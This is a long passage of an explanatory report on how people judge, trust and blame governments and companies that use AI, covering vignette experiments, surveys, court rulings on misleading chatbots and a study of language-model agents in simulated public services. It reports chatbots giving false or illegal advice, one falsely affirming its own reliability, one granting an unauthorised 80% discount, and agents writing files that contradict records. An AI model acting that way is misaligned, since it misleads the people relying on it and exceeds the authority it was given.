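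Legal scholars had feared that officials would follow algorithms to protect themselves, because an official who overrides one and turns out to be wrong looks especially foolish. Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between the judge who followed the advice and the judge who rejected it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Polish job-centre clerks were afraid of their supervisors, and fair judgment by the public would not have protected them.

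### Whom people want to hear from

Even before anything goes wrong, people may have views on who should answer for an AI system. Researchers in China asked 978 people to imagine that a system called Welfare Calculation would work out a subsidy they were owed, and that staff at the social security bureau would confirm the amount. The researchers varied who would have to account for the system (the AI itself, the company's developers or the officials who operated it) and who would hold them to account (a group of political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens). Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the arrangement was, whether they would accept the decision and how much they trusted it.

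For trust, participants preferred the operators to the developers (*d* = 0.15) and human account givers to the AI by a negligible margin (*d* = 0.03). They also preferred that citizens, rather than political leaders (*d* = 0.09) or experts (*d* = 0.13), ask the questions. The researchers suspect that participants held experts in low regard because of the experts' ties to the Chinese government. They also think the effects would be larger if the story had included a mistake.

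Even so, an agency that followed the public's preference for operators would be putting forward the people least able to explain or change the result. Operators are the officials a claimant can see, but they usually have little say in how a system works.

### Why the results differ

The experiments did not all measure the same thing.

| Experiment | What went wrong | Whom or what people judged | Difference AI made |
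|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues, Netherlands | Discrimination | Public body | No less responsibility |
| Tao and colleagues, China | Administrative error | Government authorities | Less blame |
| Bigman and colleagues, mainly US | Discrimination in hiring | The act | Less outrage |
| Bigman and colleagues, US | Discrimination in hiring | Company | None or slightly less |
| Kneer and Loi, five areas of use | Harm | Agent and supervisor | Less for the agent, more for the supervisor |
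| Ozer and colleagues, US | Fatal accident after probation | Judge | Slightly more or none |
| Welfare Calculation, China | Nothing | Who answers to whom | Officials preferred |

Much of the conflict between findings disappears when the targets of blame are considered separately, because people can blame a machine less than a person, its supervisor more, and the organisation about the same. But this doesn't reconcile the Dutch and Chinese experiments, which both measured blame of the same target, public authorities.

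One study was about discrimination and the other about error, which might explain the difference, but the motive theory predicts the opposite pattern. If people go easier on algorithms because they see less prejudice in them, automation should reduce blame on an agency most when the failure is discrimination, since an ordinary miscalculation involves no prejudice, whoever makes it. Yet automation reduced blame for error and not for discrimination. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that considerations of fairness and harm increased blame for an AI system's designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the system itself. One possible explanation is therefore that an unfair result turns people's attention from the program to whoever should have prevented it. The same research found that making a system explainable did not change how much people blamed anyone.

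Country may also explain the difference. Dutch participants had lived through the childcare benefits affair and may have learned to distrust the excuse. Participants in the Welfare Calculation experiment reported high trust in both government and AI, and if those in the other Chinese experiment felt the same way, they may have given the authorities the benefit of the doubt. But Americans, Britons and Norwegians also reacted less strongly to algorithms, so the effect can't be purely Chinese. Running the same story in the Netherlands and China would be a fairly cheap test.

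The wording of the questions probably matters as well. A father is responsible for paying for a window his small child breaks, but few people would blame him much. Participants who rate an agency's "responsibility" may be thinking about whether it should pay, while those asked about "blame" may be thinking about whether anyone behaved badly.

Asking people to divide a fixed amount of blame can also change whom they blame. In Joo's *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, some versions of the story gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* reports that participants blamed the AI more when they saw its mind as more human-like, and that when they had to distribute the blame, they tended to give the company less.

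Suppose people think an agency and a caseworker each deserve a blame rating of 80 out of 100. Asked to divide 100 points of blame between the two, they would give each 50. If an AI system that deserves a rating of 40 is also involved, the agency's share falls to 80/200, or 40 points, even though people blame the agency as much as before. Ozer and colleagues asked for separate ratings, which is one reason their participants could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge less.

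### Blame outside a vignette

Participants in Bigman and colleagues' main study of outrage earned 30 cents for reading about an imaginary company. Someone who has lost six months' wages to an automated debt might care much less about motive than they did, and would probably also have read about other victims in the newspaper. Tao and colleagues found that telling participants how deserving the victims were increased blame for the authorities, and reporters covering a scandal look for that kind of detail. People could therefore blame an agency much more after a month of news coverage than participants did in an experiment.

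Vignettes also state as fact what the parties to a real case dispute. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says nH Predict was a clinical guide that never decided coverage. A vignette based on this case would open by telling participants that the algorithm had refused the claim.

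Real officials also defend themselves, and during Robodebt they at first kept critical legal advice from the Ombudsman. A participant who has just read a short, accurate account of what happened can assign blame much better than an Australian newspaper reader could in 2018. Experimenters could come closer to real conditions by adding a minister who blames a computer error, and by telling only some participants that lawyers had warned about it.

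Even strong blame may have few consequences. Ozer and colleagues found that a judge's use of an algorithm did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. Dutch voters also kept their prime minister after the childcare benefits affair.

Some of the damage may fall on other agencies instead. *AI in the Government* reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, in which people generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one person's failure to other people. They see AI systems as more alike. An agency with a sound program could therefore lose public support because of another agency's bad one.

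## Experiments and surveys on trust, fairness and control

Most people form a view of an agency without knowing of any particular failure. They may have heard only that it uses AI, or that its new system is faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how such descriptions affect British people's trust in government and their *perceived control*, the sense that they, or people they can reach, influence the decisions that affect them.

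### Delegating to a machine

Wuttke and colleagues start from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A *principal* gives a task to an *agent* who knows more about it, or whom the principal can't always watch. A homeowner who hires a builder can see the finished wall but not what is inside it. "Agent" here means anyone or anything that acts for the principal, even a simple scoring formula. Voters delegate to politicians, who delegate to officials, who may now delegate to software.

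AI doesn't fit the theory perfectly. The theory normally assumes that agents have their own interests and may neglect the job, but software has no interests. Wuttke and colleagues reply that the principal still needs to supervise the software, because biased data or a badly specified goal can make its results differ from what the principal wants. The theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms of the contract, but agencies often have to accept a supplier's standard product, which leaves them with less control than the theory assumes.

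The framework identifies three problems with handing public tasks to AI. *Assessability* concerns whether anyone can judge how the system reaches its decisions. *Contestability* concerns whether people can challenge those decisions. *Dependency* concerns whether the government could take the task back. An agency that dismisses its experienced assessors may find five years later that nobody remembers how to do the work. All three problems can get worse as the system gets better, because a more capable agent is more tempting to rely on and harder to check. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for this pattern, in which early gains in speed encourage a government to use AI more widely, until the public notices how much control it has lost.

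### What the British experiment found

The experiment used an online sample chosen to resemble the UK population in age, sex and politics, and the researchers analysed answers from 1,198 people. Each participant read three short descriptions, one of tax administration, one of welfare claims and one of bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each:

- Human officials do the work.
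- AI does the work, with benefits such as faster decisions and lower costs.
- AI does the work with the same benefits, but nobody can tell how it decides.
- AI does the work with the same benefits, but the state can no longer manage without it.
- AI does the work with the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions.

In the last version of the welfare story, officials approve most of the AI's decisions without reviewing them properly because of staff cuts. An applicant who objects has to go through an AI-based appeal before a person reconsiders the case.

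After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on seven-point scales. Average trust was 3.21 among those who had read about human officials and 3.71 among those who had read about AI and its benefits. Those who had read about AI also had a stronger sense of losing control, at 4.50 compared with 4.14. When the AI description added one of the three problems, loss of control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell to about 2.7, below the level for human officials. It made little difference which problem the description mentioned.

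Among participants who had read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI. Only 23% of those who had read about AI's benefits did, probably because the system in the story already gave many of them what they wanted. In each group that had read about a problem, around two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

The results were weaker for welfare, where warnings about dependency and contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points compared with human officials. Differences that small could be due to chance. The human version of the welfare story also described waits of four to six weeks, overlooked documents and hardship for people in urgent need, so its readers may have had less trust to lose.

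### What the experiment cannot separate

None of the human versions said that decisions were hard to challenge, that officials gave no reasons or that the state had become dependent on anyone. The table shows the average sense of losing control, with the missing combination marked.

| Who decides | No warning | Warning that decisions are hard to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | Not tested |
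| AI, with stated benefits | 4.50 | 5.36 |

Of the total rise of 1.22 points, 0.36 came with the AI and its benefits and 0.86 with the warning. If a similar warning about human officials also added 0.86, people would mainly be objecting to decisions they can't challenge, whoever makes them. If it added almost nothing, the objection would be specific to AI. Human officials can also make decisions that people can't successfully challenge, as happened to the Dutch parents who lost at every level of the courts. But no participants read about such officials, so the researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

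The rise in trust has a similar problem. The human version of the tax story described slow, tedious checking and late refunds, while the AI version included a promise of much faster refunds. An office that hired more people and paid refunds within days might have raised trust by the same half-point.

Some questions also came close to repeating the stories. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", just after participants had read that AI made decisions quicker. One of the control questions mentioned "anonymous forces", and one tax story had described "an anonymous machine". Part of the effect may therefore reflect only careful reading. Participants were also told to imagine that their country worked as described, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the real British government less afterwards.

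However, the warnings worked as intended. In a separate pre-test with 301 people, those who read the warning about contestability were less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge a state decision they thought unfair. It was reasonable for them to feel less in control after reading it.

The experiment supports only half of the idea of failure by success. It shows that people react badly when they learn of these problems, but not that they will learn of them as AI spreads. Whether they do depends on where they get their opinions of AI in government.

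### Information and personal experience

Margalit and Raviv ran a field experiment, published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2026. In February 2023 they offered paid work to Americans on Amazon's online labour market and first asked for their views on using algorithms in public decisions such as food-stamp allocation and parole. Workers could then get either a dull job for one dollar or a more attractive one for three. Some were told that an algorithm had assigned them, and others that a member of staff had. In fact, everyone did the same job, rating the tone of eight comments by experts. Each worker's eight comments were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion.

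Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers answered a survey from what seemed to be a different employer. Working under an algorithm had not changed their views on AI in public policy, even among those it had given the worse job. Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had noticed it. Many complained that an algorithm couldn't know how well they would perform, but workers assigned by a person made much the same complaint about her.

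Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Sceptics became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and supporters became less so after reading critical ones, so people were not simply picking out whatever confirmed their opinions. Views on using AI for parole, where support was lowest to begin with, hardly changed.

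In King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, Margalit describes this openness as a perhaps temporary opportunity to build cross-party support for regulating AI in the public interest. The opportunity may already have narrowed, since only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time and people with more experience of AI may hold firmer opinions.

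The finding about experience may differ from the earlier experiments, in which people generalised from one AI system's failure to others, because the workers had no clear evidence that the algorithm had made a mistake. They had only received an unwelcome decision that cost them two dollars. Someone who lost a disability benefit to an obvious error might well turn against automated decisions in general. For smaller disappointments, the result suggests that wider use of AI will not produce the public reaction that Wuttke and colleagues expect unless people hear about its problems from a newspaper, an inquiry or a neighbour.

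### Three objects of trust

These studies all concern trust in a broad sense, but they measure different things: confidence in the tool, acceptance of the decision and trust in the institution. A person can have one without the others. Ruth, the invented claimant whose file wrongly records that she can walk 200 metres, might believe that the department's software is generally accurate and still be sure that it is wrong about her. After winning her appeal, she might accept the new decision but distrust the department more than ever because it took 37 weeks to listen.

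Wuttke and colleagues measured trust in the institution very generally, by asking about the government as a whole. Margalit and Raviv asked whether people would accept a type of tool for certain jobs, which is closer to reliance than to trust as most philosophers use the words. Neither study asked people to judge a particular decision, like the one a claimant receives in a letter.

An agency that wants to know whether its new system has damaged trust should specify whether it means trust in the tool or trust in the agency. Confidence in the tool could rise because it has become more accurate, while trust in the agency falls because nobody answers the telephone. A single survey question about "trust in AI in government" could miss both changes.

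### Reasons and perceived fairness

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people, chosen to resemble the German population, about particular decisions. Participants read letters about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a place at a bilingual nursery and a graduate who had applied for a master's degree. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others were unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

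The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the mother's case, one told her only that there was no place for her child. A second added that the authority allocated places under the applicable regulations, which did not explain the decision. A third listed the general criteria. The last two also dealt with her own application. One said that the nurseries she had chosen were full, and the other said that she could have received an offer if she had considered nurseries further away.

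The researchers averaged participants' seven-point ratings of how fair the outcome and the procedure were. Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones by more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason, an empty one or only general criteria. When the letter explained the individual case, the gap shrank to 0.17 points for the direct reason and 0.21 for the "what if" version. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

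Giving a reason made more difference than who made the decision. An automated letter with a direct individual reason scored an estimated 0.64 points higher than a signed letter with no reason. An agency that wants people to see its decisions as fair might therefore do better to give such reasons in its letters than to add an official's name.

The signature did matter, however, adding almost 0.6 points when the letter gave no reasons, even though nothing in it suggested that the official could or would change the decision. Davies's account of accountability sinks implied that people would find a powerless human about as frustrating as a machine. This result is some evidence against that, unless participants assumed that a person who signs a letter can also reconsider the decision. Real recipients might assume the same and find out when they phone that the official can't.

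In the nursery case, participants thought the direct reason was fairer than the "what if" version, whether or not a person had made the decision. The "what if" version may have sounded as if the mother was to blame for choosing nurseries near her home.

More worryingly, even an empty reason, a bare reference to the regulations, made both human and automated decisions seem fairer than no reason, averaged over the three cases. In the university case, when a person had signed the letter, participants rated the empty reason about as highly as a full individual one. Henning and Langenbach conclude that public agencies can already benefit from quite minimal explanations. That is probably true, but an empty reason gives the applicant nothing she could use in an appeal. A court deciding whether an explanation meets a legal duty should give little weight to how satisfied people are with it.

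Perceived fairness may not change what people do either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. Henning and Langenbach also kept their reasons short and clear, and each decision depended on simple facts such as whether a nursery was full. An honest explanation of a risk score built from dozens of weak correlations would be much harder to write and might reassure people less.

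### How much human involvement people want

The same review describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich, published in 2020, in which participants considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. They consistently judged fully autonomous decisions illegitimate. Governments often cite this preference when they promise to keep a human in the loop, but it doesn't establish how much the human has to do.

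*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 43 people renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a kiosk. It looked like an intelligent self-service kiosk, but a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants the AI decided alone, for others a person supervised it, and for the rest a person decided with the AI's advice. These differences had no statistically significant effects on how people rated the kiosk.

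That is weak evidence that the arrangement doesn't matter. With about 14 people in each group, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference larger than one standard deviation. They would have needed about 90 people per group to detect a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, the size of the outrage gap in the American hiring experiment. Aljuneidi and colleagues think the result reveals the limits of standard questionnaires, but the small sample is a simpler explanation.

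The researchers learned more from interviews, in which participants said they wanted the kiosk's efficiency but also human oversight that was meaningful rather than symbolic. They asked for a conversation before the decision, so that their circumstances would be considered, and another afterwards to help them appeal. The first conversation could have saved Ruth most of her trouble, because someone would have asked how far she can walk on a bad day.

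In the interviews, people said they wanted an official who really examines the case, but a signature was enough to make the German letters seem fairer to readers. A claimant can't tell from a letter how long the official spent on her file, so an agency can get much of the benefit of human oversight without paying for it. The Polish job-centre clerks rarely changed a result, but they would have looked like adequate oversight to an outsider.

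### Compared with whom?

People's answers also depend on what they have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once if AI chose the candidates and once if human recruiters did. The researchers varied only the order of the two questions.

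People worried more about human recruiters if they had been asked about AI first, and less about AI if they had been asked about human recruiters first. The comparison made AI look better in both orders. The university gives no effect sizes, so the shifts may be small.

This could be an improvement in people's reasoning, because people asked about AI alone may compare it with perfection, whereas Young and colleagues recommended comparing automated systems with unaided officials. It could also be a flaw, because the participants learned nothing new about any AI system. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that an administration could win acceptance by talking about biased officials instead of showing that its own system is fair.

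The American workers were less impressed by that argument when it was stated openly. Of those who had read favourable comments about AI, 26% chose the one about AI's accuracy as the most persuasive, and only 7% chose the one saying that human judgement suffers from emotion and fatigue. A comparison may sway people even when they don't consider it a good reason, which would make the tactic Stoeckel describes hard for them to notice.

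### Support in Britain and Japan

If trust in AI partly depends on trust in the government that uses it, some governments will find automation easier to introduce than others. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) analysed survey answers from 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan, collected in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI in public administration from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

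| Task | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and routine | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex | 2.23 | 2.75 |

Pickering and colleagues describe both publics as relatively open to AI for routine work, which is generous because only the Japanese average for simple tasks is above the midpoint of 3, and only slightly. The preference for simple tasks is clearer and fits the advice to automate work that needs little discretion, but the survey did not define either kind of task. Robodebt averaged people's incomes, which many people would probably call a simple and routine calculation.

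In both countries, people who trusted the government were more supportive of AI. Among otherwise similar British respondents, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks. Someone with the highest trust would be about 0.8 points more supportive than someone with the lowest. That difference roughly halved when the researchers also controlled for people's feelings about AI. Believing that AI has many beneficial uses predicted support much more strongly than trust did.

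A survey like this can't show that trust in government causes support for AI. Hopeful people may give more favourable answers about both. If the link is causal, it probably runs in both directions, since Wuttke and colleagues found that descriptions of government AI changed trust in government. A trusted government could then earn more trust by introducing a good system, while a distrusted one might get little credit for the same system.

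This would also affect whose consent a government gets. People who have had a benefit wrongly stopped have good reason to distrust the government, and they are likely to depend on its next automated system. A national average gives them no more weight than someone who rarely deals with the state except to renew a passport.

### When more trust is a bad sign

More trust is good only when an institution deserves it, by O'Neill's standard. Too little trust also does harm. Someone who distrusts a benefits agency may fail to claim money she is entitled to, and politicians may abandon an accurate system because the public dislikes it. Henning and Langenbach point out that people are also more willing to obey the law and cooperate with officials when they think procedures are fair.

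A claimant who trusts a wrong decision may not appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal successfully. It then adds a reassuring sentence to its letters that gives no information, and successful appeals fall to 60. The agency's fairness ratings rise, its tribunal costs fall and 40 more people lose money they were owed. An agency that looked only at its ratings would consider the change a success. None of the experiments described here measured appeals, so they don't show whether this happens.

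By this standard, the drop in trust that Wuttke and colleagues found is partly encouraging. Participants were right to trust the government less after reading that officials approved decisions unread and that mistakes were rarely corrected. The effect of the empty reason is a bad sign, because such a reason would fit a wrong decision as well as a correct one.

Researchers could test whether an explanation helps people trust the right decisions. They could give participants a claimant's medical records and a decision letter, with a mistake in half the letters. A good explanation should raise trust in the correct decisions and lower it in the wrong ones. A reason specific to the claimant might well do both, because it includes a fact that participants could check against the records.

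## Chatbots and agents that answer for institutions

Many people now talk to an institution's software before anyone has made a decision about them. A wrong answer from a chatbot can do as much harm as a wrong decision, but the person usually gets no letter and has nothing to appeal. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may never apply.

### When a company's chatbot is wrong

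Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. That policy was on another page of the website, which the chatbot's answer had linked to.

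British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

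The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline's best chance was to dispute that this reliance was reasonable, since Moffatt could have followed the link. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

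Small-claims rulings like this one don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it cited. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and warned users that it could make mistakes could argue more convincingly that it had taken care and that nobody should have relied on the answer.

German courts have since been stricter. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two doctors as specialists. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data behind them. A consumer organisation had brought the case under the law on misleading commercial practices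 and, according to the law firm CMS, sought an injunction against the false statements. Such a case can proceed without a customer who lost money and kept a screenshot.

In June another German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. If other courts agree, disclaimers will protect companies much less than they might hope.

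A Chinese court reached the opposite result, but on different facts. A man surnamed Liang asked a general AI platform about a university. The chatbot gave the wrong location for its main campus, insisted that it was right and offered to bet 100,000 yuan on it. The Hangzhou Internet Court found no legal intent behind the promise and did not make the developer pay, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). Few people would take a chatbot's bet about a campus as company policy, but Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own refunds.

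Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, an unauthorised deal can bind a business if the business led the customer to reasonably believe that its agent could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop's chatbot that had no authority to give discounts but gave a customer a coupon for 80% off. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A court might well have sided with the owner, because a customer has less reason to believe that a chatbot may grant such a large discount than that it may explain a refund policy.

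### When a government's chatbot is wrong

New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. Besides giving the wrong advice about tips mentioned earlier, the chatbot said that shops could refuse cash, which is illegal, and that landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a panel at which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government," he said. He seems to have meant that a government must not lose people's trust that way, but his remark was also nearly right as a prediction that governments would not be held legally liable as Air Canada was.

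After reporters exposed the chatbot's errors in March 2024, the city told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot still answered "yes" when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. It stayed online for almost two more years. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars, and had it taken down by February 2026. He had raised it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap.

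A business owner who had followed the advice and received a fine would have had a weak case against the city, because American law gives people little protection when they rely on informal government guidance. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, which draws on work by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, taxpayers cannot hold the federal tax agency to informal guidance that was wrong in their favour, even to avoid a penalty. In one of the professors' examples, retold in the journal, a graduate who uses the agency's online assistant and wrongly concludes that she can deduct the cost of an MBA still owes the tax.

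Part of this rule is justified, because if an official's mistake could bind the government, a careless or corrupt official could spend money that no legislature had approved. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1990, when it refused six months of disability benefits to Charles Richmond. He had earned more than the limit after a federal employee gave him out-of-date advice about it.

The argument is much weaker for penalties. If the state waives a fine for someone who followed its advice, she still has to pay the tax she owes. Blank and Osofsky therefore recommended that agencies at least protect people who reasonably rely on automated guidance from penalties. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, did not adopt the idea, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but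 Accuracy Concerns Remain*. An agency that might worry about people rephrasing a question until they got a convenient answer could usually detect this from the transcript.

Protecting the person who asked the chatbot would still not help everyone harmed by its advice. A waiter who never used the chatbot could lose his tips because his employer followed its advice. He would need to keep his claim against the employer even if the city forgave the employer's fine.

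The UK government launched GOV.UK Chat nationally in May 2026, partly to relieve its telephone helplines. MLex's *AI chatbot for UK govt services advice to be rollout nationally* (2026) reports that the chatbot uses more than 80,000 official web pages to answer questions about subjects such as benefits, pensions and taxes. The government's own tests found it 90% accurate. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy in a smaller test of tax questions. When asked about someone who gives a house to their sister, the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise, although such a gift can lead to a tax bill.

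Another answer was misleading because of its order. A pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a winter fuel payment, and the answer began with a confident "No". The advice to check total income, which determines whether the payment must be repaid, came later. Shorter answers are not an easy solution, since the Open Data Institute found that AI models answered questions about government services less accurately when researchers made the models more concise.

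The consumer organisation Which? points out that people who act on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owe the tax and may face a penalty. Incorrect advice can bind the British tax authority, but one condition is that the taxpayer's reliance on it was reasonable. The government makes reasonable reliance harder to show by telling users always to check the linked guidance, whereas Moffatt won because a customer did not have to double-check the airline's chatbot. LITRG sensibly advises users to take screenshots.

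Officials give wrong answers too. In 2025, staff from Canada's auditor general made 167 test calls to the country's tax agency. Human agents correctly answered just over 54% of general questions about benefits or business taxes, but only 17% of those about individual taxes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that the agency's older, rule-based chatbot, Charlie, answered correctly about a third of the time. The agency also has a generative chatbot, which it planned to extend from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000 in November 2025 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2025).

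Officials also made mistakes in the Canadian test, so it is unfair to judge a chatbot against an official who is always right. The Canadian and British tests used different questions, however, so they don't show that GOV.UK Chat is five times as accurate as a Canadian official.

One advantage of chatbots is that their conversations are already in writing, so an agency that discovers a wrong answer could search for everyone who received it. Users of GOV.UK Chat sign in with an email address, so the government could send them a correction. But this would require keeping a record of people's questions about their money and health, and some people might then ask fewer of them.

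### Whether callers can still reach a person

A wrong answer does less harm if the caller can easily ask someone else. Reaching a person at Canada's tax agency became much harder in 2024–25, when about a third of its more than 32 million calls reached a human agent, compared with half the year before. The agency sent 8.6 million calls to an automated menu without offering a person, six times as many as the year before. It had also cut the number of agents by 22%. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the surveys covered less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who had failed to reach an agent.

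The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reports better results. Automation handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in the financial year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before. The average wait to speak to staff peaked at 30 minutes in January that year and fell to seven by September. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) confirms these figures but shows that the agency counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September, people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and people who chose a callback waited just over an hour.

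The chatbot was probably not the only reason for the improvement. In July, the agency began moving about 1,000 staff a day from local offices to the phones, and the average wait nearly halved that month. About 25 million calls that year still ended without service. Some callers gave up, and others never got their callback because the agency cancels unanswered requests at the end of each day.

*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 informal test calls to the Social Security phone bot by AARP, which represents older Americans. The bot failed on some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. A client of Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, called about a disputed overpayment and heard about a retirement programme for railway workers. The bot hung up on other clients once it had classed their questions as answered. Dama says the bot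 has improved dramatically, but many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a person to help them work out what to ask. Callers who want a person can try saying "agent".

An agency may not notice these failures, because call volumes do little to distinguish people who gave up from people who got their answer. Social Security callers who speak only to the automated system get no survey after the call. Some people also avoid chatbots. In *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), 318 Chinese participants saw more risk in a government chatbot than in a human agent and were less willing to use the service. The article also cites earlier research in which chatbots reduced people's willingness to contact government by up to 18.1%.

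### What agents do with an open instruction

Biometric Update reports that the UK government also wants GOV.UK Chat to progress "from providing answers to performing actions". Such an agent can do more harm than a chatbot, because a wrong step may take effect before anyone reads about it. It may also do much less than its users expect.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten language models as agents in four simulated public services: a city's budget office, a hospital planning its wards, a college preparing a course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its waterways. Each agent had a folder of records that contained problems to find, such as pending reviews, gaps in the data and unequal provision. Each agent could read and write files and run simple programs for up to 50 turns. Only the agent changed the folder's contents, so the researchers could attribute every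 new file to it.

The main experiment had 2,400 runs. In three-quarters of them, the instruction was open, for example "Do what you want." In the rest, the agent had to write a short summary of the files. The researchers later added 600 runs with a more realistic open instruction, and the table gives the results of those added runs for the nine models used in both experiments.

| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced work |
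|---|---|---|
| Three open instructions | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
| Summarise the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

An open instruction gives an agent what Young and colleagues call artificial discretion, but these agents mostly did not use it. They spent much of their time rereading files. When given an explicit task, they usually produced something, but half the time they had not opened the records they were meant to summarise. Some may have understood the request for a summary of "the files in the directory" as a request for a list of them, so the experiment probably overstates how often an agent would ignore records it clearly needed.

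The measure of production is also generous, because it counts even an empty file. Only 9.3% of the open runs ended with a file containing specific, correct information about the records. Another 1.4% ended with a file that contradicted the records, for instance by giving a wrong budget figure. In about a third of the open runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the researchers recorded a sensible question as inaction.

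Most of the models were small or old when the research appeared in November 2026. They included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best, so the low rate of production is weak evidence of what a leading model would do. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced one model in the added runs, may be more relevant. It worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, far more often than any other model, and a more active agent gives staff more work to check. It also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs, which no other model did under that instruction.

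Agencies don't always use the best models, either. Kozachek and Srivastava describe how their university chose an assistant to advise applicants. Data protection rules and a preference for open European models limited the options. The university selected Mistral-Small-2603, which had written very few files in the test, none of which contradicted the records. That choice is defensible for admissions because a missing answer usually does less harm there than a false one.

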